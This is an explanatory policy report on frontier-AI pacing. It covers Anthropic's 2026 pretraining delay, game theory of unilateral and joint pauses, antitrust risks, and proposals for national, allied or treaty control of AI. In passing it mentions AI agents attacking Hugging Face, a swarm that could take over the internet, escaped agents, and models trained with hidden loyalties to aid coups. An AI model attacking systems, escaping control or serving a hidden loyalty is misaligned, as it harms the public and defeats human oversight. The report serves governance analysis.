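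| Framework | Main promise | If rivals are less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause if the next level's safeguards are not ready | Looser limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Much the same, with interim safeguards allowed | Possibly lower safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
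| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, published safety goals and outside review | No promise to stop alone while others continue |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards before releasing a "high" capability model, and during development of a "critical" one | Possibly lower safeguards, under four conditions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Safeguards once a model reaches a "critical capability level" | Its own adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt them |

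The exception in Anthropic's policy had originally covered an emergency caused by a rogue state, but it was widened to cover ordinary carelessness by another developer. If Anthropic used the 2024 exception, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In May 2025 Anthropic also removed some insider threats from its security standard, eight days before it released the first model the standard applied to.

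Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the unilateral promise. In an interview quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead". TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

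Kaplan's reasoning is coherent, because a careful company that drops out leaves the frontier to others. But the same reasoning was available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise anyway and won credit for it. Outsiders can place little reliance on a promise that a company can rewrite when it is about to become hard to keep. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them from that year. Some revisions tightened the policy. According to Anthropic's changelog, version 3.2 gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

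OpenAI's exception has more detailed conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own safeguards only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it announces the change, and it stays more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions. The conditions would stop OpenAI from becoming less careful than the least careful developer, but they also let that developer influence how careful OpenAI has to be.

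### What Anthropic announced

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei argued that developers should slow down. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He changed his mind after AI systems began to speed up the development of their successors and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worried that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

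The essay proposed that developers give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first proposal and has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. The aim was to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

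Along with the pretraining delay, Anthropic announced that it had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and had limited its staff's use of one frontier model while testing continued. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Existing models stayed on sale, including two released on 9 November. Smaller-scale research also continued, and Amodei expected it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

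Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve the capabilities of future models. Amodei wants a law to set this period at 60 to 90 days for every developer.

The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, but one day's price change is weak evidence of how investors would react to a pause that reduced its revenue.

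A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether an outsider could tell this delay from normal scheduling. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would then have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. The public cannot rule this out, but embedded evaluators could if they can see the original training schedule and how the company used its chips.

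### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of difference

Using a computer model of AI progress, the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The number is small because Anthropic has delayed one training run but not the research behind it. During the six-week delay, its staff can keep testing better algorithms on smaller models, with help from existing versions of Claude. The January run can use whatever they discover. The main loss is the help the new model would have given researchers in the meantime.

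A simplified calculation gives a result of the same size. If the new model would make research 6 per cent faster than the old one, a 42-day delay would lose 42 × 0.06, or about 2.5 days of research. If the new model would make research 50 per cent faster, the same delay would lose 21 days. The 6 per cent is only an illustration, but the example shows that the estimate depends heavily on how much better each new model is at AI research.

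The estimate of 2 to 3 days measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how well prepared Anthropic is by then. If its engineers use the six weeks to fix a vulnerability that would have let a spy copy the weights, the delay could be very valuable even if progress hardly slows. The estimate also excludes the effects of moving 100 people to safety work and of any rivals following Anthropic's example.

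Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay can be substantial for a product launch even if the forecast is right, since one model can arrive six weeks late while the research behind later models barely slips. But to the extent that Anthropic makes up the time, the delay sets it back by less than six weeks.

In the same forecasting model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic repeats it for every new frontier model, because the delays accumulate. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Here too, research continues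 during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about four months. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 per cent cap on the compute for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would gain about a year because it would slow the research. These estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. They also rest on uncertain measurements. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

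### Why a company hesitates to pause alone

Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own but wants a wait of 60 to 90 days if its rivals must do the same. A small table shows why, using two companies, A and B, that each decide whether to pause or race. The numbers are invented and rate how good each outcome is for each company, counting both profit and safety.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
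| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both companies prefer a joint pause (worth 3 to each) to a race (worth 1 to each). But A does better by racing whether B pauses (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result changes if racing alone is less attractive than it looks. A company that feared catastrophe enough might value racing alone at 2, and would then gladly pause if it trusted the other company to do the same. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI both responded favourably to Amodei's September plan. Their responses might mean that they see the game this way, but a company can voice support without intending to pause.

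Amodei also believes that careful companies can improve their own payoff through what he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Recruits may well persuade a rival to publish more safety research, but they are much less likely to persuade it to stop a training run worth billions.

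A company could also pause on condition that others follow. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which a developer stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if its rivals carry on. Suppose A tries this for three months of a year and, using the numbers in the table, gets 0 in those months. If B then joins, A gets 3 a month for the other nine months, or 27 in total. If B doesn't, both race and A gets 9. Racing all year would have given A 12, so the pause is worth trying if the chance that B joins is more than one in six. B has a reason to join, since it can no longer race alone once A resumes.

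The calculation assumes that A can catch up after three months, which is doubtful if AI is speeding up its own development. Irving also points out that conditional promises are harder for companies to act on than they look, because someone has to decide from ambiguous evidence whether rivals have paused.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) rejects the whole bargaining approach. He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. Amodei says he believes safe AI is possible and would stop if he came to believe otherwise. So they disagree mainly about how dangerous Anthropic's own work is. If A's racing could by itself kill everyone, a payoff of 4 for racing is wrong.

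### When others can see and punish a breach

Suppose both companies agree to pause, and a company that secretly races is caught with probability *p* and then faces a penalty *F*. Cheating is now worth 4 − *pF* on average, compared with 3 for keeping the agreement, so a company gains by cheating only if *pF* is less than 1. To deter cheating, inspectors would have to catch more than half of all breaches if the penalty were 2, but only more than a tenth if it were 10.

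Detection can deter cheating even without a fine, because the other company can end its own pause. Suppose a pause lasts 12 months and B cheats from the start until A finds out after *k* months, and both then race. B gets 4 for each month before discovery and 1 for each month after it, or 12 + 3*k* in total. Keeping the agreement would have given it 36, so B gains by cheating from the start only if the cheating stays hidden for more than eight months.

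But a company close to a decisive breakthrough might need only two months of secret work, and A would then rejoin the race too late. Inspectors have to find a breach faster than a company can turn it into a lasting lead, so a yearly audit would be too slow if developers are a few months apart.

Embedded evaluators could notice a secret training run within days. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Evaluators can report a breach but have no power to stop it, and they may hesitate to embarrass a company that invited them in. Amodei therefore wants a law requiring every frontier developer to admit them. He also wants the government to be able to block the training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.

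*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests a way to check that a developer has observed a waiting period. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact model weights. The waiting period would start on the day the auditor received the hash, and until it ended the company could use that version only for safety testing. The hash would prove which model the company had registered without revealing the weights. The auditor would still need records of what staff and AI agents were running, to make sure nobody had used the model for other work early. Anthropic's 14-day promise covers only models that advance the frontier, so someone must also check how the company decides which ones do.

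OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to train models with perplexity below an agreed level until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Perplexity is a number, so it is easier to check against a limit than a written safety argument is. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that developers could game the limit. For example, a company could train a highly capable model never to use the letter Z, which would make its perplexity on ordinary text much higher than its abilities warranted.

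Any such arrangement among American companies leaves out Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are usually 6 to 12 months behind. A joint American pause longer than that would amount to a unilateral pause by the United States, unless the US and Chinese governments had reached an agreement.

### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to hold back better products is close to the standard example. On 18 September 2026, days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal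 agreement.

To win, the subscribers must show that the companies agreed with each other. Executives can say similar things in public and even act alike without an agreement. A company that delays a model on its own initiative, as Anthropic did, faces much less legal risk. Still, a successful plaintiff can collect three times the damages, so company lawyers have reason to be careful even about a weak claim.

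Good intentions are not a reliable defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies could argue that a temporary pause for testing differs from a ban on price competition, but they would be taking a risk.

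According to the same Associated Press report, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Who is right depends on what the companies discuss. They can probably share test methods and accident reports without much antitrust risk. An agreement not to start a large training run before a certain date, which is the kind that would produce a joint pause, is much riskier.

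Companies could also use a waiver to hide ordinary collusion. Karpf, who distrusts the industry's wish to police itself, notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company has an interest in limits that keep others from catching up, even if its concern about safety is sincere.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department can already issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. A favorable letter would make prosecution unlikely, but it would not stop customers from suing, as the chatbot subscribers did. If Congress instead required every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, the companies would not need to agree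 with each other to do so. They could also lobby for that law together, because antitrust law generally protects joint appeals to the government.

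## Proposals for a public or international body to control frontier AI

Several proposals would put frontier AI under the control of one government or a group of governments. They go further than a law requiring every American developer to wait 60 days before using a new model, which would leave companies in charge of training and would not bind developers in China. The four designs below differ most in whether they would let anyone build more capable models.

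| | Four linked institutions | National project | Joint laboratory | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips | Companies, and later a shared allied project | The government and its contractors | Member states together | Their present owners, in declared facilities |
| Who may train frontier models | Approved companies, later mainly the allied project | The project | The laboratory, and in strict versions nobody else | Nobody |
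| Who inspects | National regulators and an international agency | The government itself | The members, who watch each other | American and Chinese inspectors, and a technical body |
| What happens to those who refuse | They get no advanced chips | Companies lose contracts or chips; foreign states face export controls | They get no share of the results | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force |

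### Chips in return for oversight

Belfield wrote the most gradual of these designs in 2024 and posted it online in July 2025. It starts with national regulators. Before a very large training run, a developer would give the regulator a written case that the run was acceptably safe, and might eventually need the regulator's approval to proceed. Regulators would also check the developer's security, collect usage reports from data centres and test models before release. A company that refused to comply could not accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier run.

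An International AI Agency would then make national rules consistent, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear safeguards. It would set standards, inspect companies and data centres, and help its members share the benefits of AI. Its powers would probably grow slowly, since the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections.

The agency's leverage would come from a "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would export the most advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. Belfield takes the idea from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets its members supply nuclear material only under IAEA safeguards. A country could not get around this restriction by stockpiling, because chips fall behind the frontier within a few years. Only a few governments would have to agree at first, since the main suppliers are in the United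 States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

Unlike the present American export controls, Belfield's agreement would let China regain access to the best chips by accepting safety inspections. China might not accept the offer, since Beijing has let in so few of the licensed H200s. The offer would matter more to the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, which import advanced chips and have no chip industry comparable to China's. Belfield expects the agency to begin without China, and acknowledges that excluded countries might resent the arrangement, smuggle chips or build their own supply chains.

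In the last step, the United States, its allies and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and OpenAI would build shared clusters and train frontier models together. The project would be modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries receive technology and contracts partly according to what they pay. It would begin with a pilot and later absorb other frontier projects. Belfield argued that states might need to pool their money because a frontier cluster could soon cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Private companies have since committed to spending that much, so the case for an allied project now depends more on who should control the models than on who can afford them.

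### A national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, under army command and with private contractors. The commission suggested long-term contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Under such contracts, companies could keep many of the chips while the government decided what to run on them. The commission left most other questions open, including whether rival American developers could continue.

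The US government could not easily force AI companies to stop their own frontier development or join a government project. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because Congress had not authorised it. A compulsory merger of AI companies would therefore probably need a new statute, and the Constitution would require the government to compensate owners for any property it took. Other countries would have no say in the project, and nobody outside the government would inspect it unless Congress or a treaty required inspections.

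### A joint laboratory

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to its member states, which share the cost of accelerators that few of them could afford alone. A similar laboratory for AI would own a large cluster, and its members would decide together what to train. Some supporters want it to do only safety research, and others want it to build frontier models.

An AI laboratory that copied CERN exactly would not end a race to develop advanced AI, because CERN does not stop anyone from building an accelerator elsewhere. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a stricter version, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else, and to enforce the ban they would need to detect secret training runs.

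Belfield sees military value as a deeper difference between AI and particle physics. CERN can publish its results because they have little military use, while the weights of a frontier model are a strategic asset that any member of a shared laboratory might copy. Belfield therefore considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. Yet a laboratory without China would leave out the country Americans most fear racing against, and would look to the Chinese government much like an American-led alliance.

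### A treaty against more capable models

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose stopping the race between AI developers instead of merging the developers. MIRI is a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The draft treaty would hold AI near its present level, possibly for decades, until researchers can build superintelligence safely. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium.

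The MIRI draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3 and about one five-hundredth of the estimated compute for Grok 4. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve a run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs would have no oversight. Developers could still use existing models, but could train them further with no more than 10²³ FLOP.

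Within 120 days, countries would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could watch it. Owners would keep their chips. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second:

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week

The same chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with a small hidden cluster could easily exceed the monitoring threshold but would struggle to reach the banned range.

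Better algorithms would weaken these limits, as they weaken the thresholds in existing laws. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after three years a single H100 could do the work of 27 today, more than the 16-chip cluster. The treaty would therefore also ban research on more efficient training and better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 relevant researchers. The research ban is still the most intrusive part of the treaty, and the hardest to check, because a few people can work on a new algorithm without a large data centre.

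Countries that broke the rules would first face measures such as sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, other members could sabotage their computers, seize chips or attack data centres. The same would apply to countries that never signed. A member could leave with a year's notice, but would have to give up or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The paper acknowledges that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

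A serious weakness of the treaty is that the United States and China could each veto inspections of suspected secret sites on their own territory. They would be the first members of its executive council, which must agree unanimously before inspectors can enter such a site. The proposal anticipates that both countries would also rely on their intelligence services, but intelligence may only raise a suspicion that an inspection would have to confirm or rule out.

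AI progress has also weakened one of the draft's assumptions. In August 2025, the draft held that existing models could not clearly speed up AI research very much, so limits on training might be enough. By Anthropic's own estimate, Claude now leads a substantial part of the company's research. If such models kept running, they could look for better algorithms without any forbidden training run. Inspectors would have to monitor what the models were doing, which the draft considers much harder than detecting when a new one is created.

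### The argument over a single project

Supporters of centralising AI development mainly want to end the race between companies. A developer with no domestic rival could spend months testing a model without losing customers. A merged project would also pool the companies' compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 3.5 times what OpenAI used alone. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, so that difference equals about nine months of growth. The project could use this lead for safety work, but it could just as easily use it to develop AI faster.

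Merging frontier developers into a single project might also improve security. Suppose each of five developers had a 10 per cent chance of losing its model weights to spies in a given year. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. A single project would do better if its own risk were below that. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that private laboratories could not protect their secrets from China and that the government would have to step in. But a single project would also be the main target for spies. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed secrets out of the Manhattan Project despite military security, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design.

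A single point of control would make a pause easier to order, and easier to negotiate if China also had a single project. But it would remove some independent checks. If the project relied on a flawed test for deception, there would be no other frontier developer to find the flaw. Staff would also have less power. In 2023 OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave for Microsoft, but staff could not do this if only one employer were allowed to do the work. Their weaker position might help a cautious board resist them, but it might also help a reckless leader ignore them.

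In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford, weighed the effects of centralising Western AGI development. They expected centralisation to reduce racing between Western companies but thought it might intensify the race with China, and they found its effect on security unclear. They were more confident that it would concentrate power, and leaned against it mainly for that reason. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a Manhattan Project for AI would be hard to hide and could provoke China to race harder or sabotage the project.

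A declared national programme to reach superintelligence first would remove much of Beijing's remaining doubt that the leading American companies are instruments of national policy. Beijing may already see them that way, in which case a formal project would change little. Export controls and government testing of American models before release make that more plausible than it was in 2024.

### Who would control the controllers

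Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, examines the most extreme danger of concentrated power. A coup normally needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the state running. If AI systems could do this work, these people could no longer stop a coup by refusing to take part.

The paper describes several routes to such a coup. A leader could openly make AI systems loyal to one person, or someone inside a developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to its successors. A small group could also keep exclusive access to models much better than anyone else's at planning, weapons design or hacking. The paper recommends auditing models for hidden loyalties, training them to refuse to help with a coup, and giving several independent bodies access to powerful models.

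Those protections are harder to provide with only one developer. If there are several, a rival's models could help expose a plot or defend against it. A private company can also refuse a government's demands, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon wanted it to drop its ban on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans. In a government project, that refusal would have to come from employees, Congress or the courts.

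Private development does not guarantee a balance of power either. Scher and colleagues argue that on the present course, between one and ten people could control superintelligence, with little public oversight. They admit that a government could abuse their treaty's powers to track chips and researchers, but think the danger is smaller if nobody has superintelligence. Their treaty would still give the United States and China a veto over much of the world's AI development.

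Belfield proposes that several democracies share control of frontier AI. Belfield compares private, national and allied projects, and ranks the allied one first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoidance of hostile races and resistance to misuse. It ranks second for security, behind a national project, and last for feasibility. These rankings are judgments, and they depend on the allies having real influence. If the United States owned the cluster and could train models without the others' consent, an allied project would offer little more protection than a national one.

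### What nobody can yet verify

Belfield's first steps need little new technology. Six companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and the largest cloud providers, could start a register of advanced chips from records they already keep, and auditors could check it at random. Later steps include chips that stop working without a renewed licence and training runs that cannot start until several governments approve them cryptographically. Engineers have not yet built either mechanism into AI chips in a form that governments could trust to resist a determined state.

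A national project could start with existing technology, but its claim to better security depends on resisting the best foreign spies. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government, grades AI security from level 1 to level 5. When Belfield wrote, no company had reached even level 3, which should stop most criminal groups and insiders. A joint laboratory would also have to protect model weights from its own members. Recent chips can encrypt a model while it runs, but nobody has shown that this would stop a government with physical access to the machines.

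Of these proposals, the treaty depends most on technology. Ansari finds that the tools a treaty needs most, such as secure operation counters and cryptographic proof of what a chip has trained, are the least developed. Scher and colleagues would begin with human inspectors and switch off any chips that could not be verified. Inspectors could also slow the connections between chips, which would hinder training more than inference because ordinary training moves far more data between chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could be monitored securely from a distance.

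Finding small clusters is another problem, because the treaty's limit is only 16 H100-equivalents. The authors think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre with 10,000, are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100.

### How far governments have moved

No government had adopted any of these designs by early December 2026. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its ambition to the Manhattan Project's. It connects the Department of Energy's supercomputers and scientific data to speed up scientific research using AI, but does not take over frontier companies or stop them from training models.

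Other public computing programmes mainly widen access. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC as shared resources between private ownership and state regulation. In 2023, a federal task force proposed $2.6 billion over six years for the American programme, less than Anthropic spent on computing in an average month in the third quarter of 2026. EuroHPC's JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, which opened in 2025, has about 24,000 chips comparable to the H100. It could repeat the Llama 3 training run in about seven weeks if scientists used it for nothing else, but OpenAI had about 70 times as much compute at the end of 2025. Such machines let universities study AI independently, but they give governments no control over frontier AI.

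International bodies have even less power over developers. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to assess evidence on AI, but the panel cannot inspect companies. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, emphasizing access for developing countries.

The most important talks are between the United States and China. Officials discussed AI during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their public statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used almost the same wording. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*,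 reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued its working groups.

On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the next talks, planned around a summit in Shenzhen the following week, should include sharing ways to test advanced models before release. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Both positions are far from the MIRI treaty, which would require the United States to give up that lead.

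Scher and colleagues recommend an incident channel as one early step, and it could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, however, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government can also report only what it knows, and it may learn of an incident like the Hugging Face attack only after the developer has traced it to its own models.
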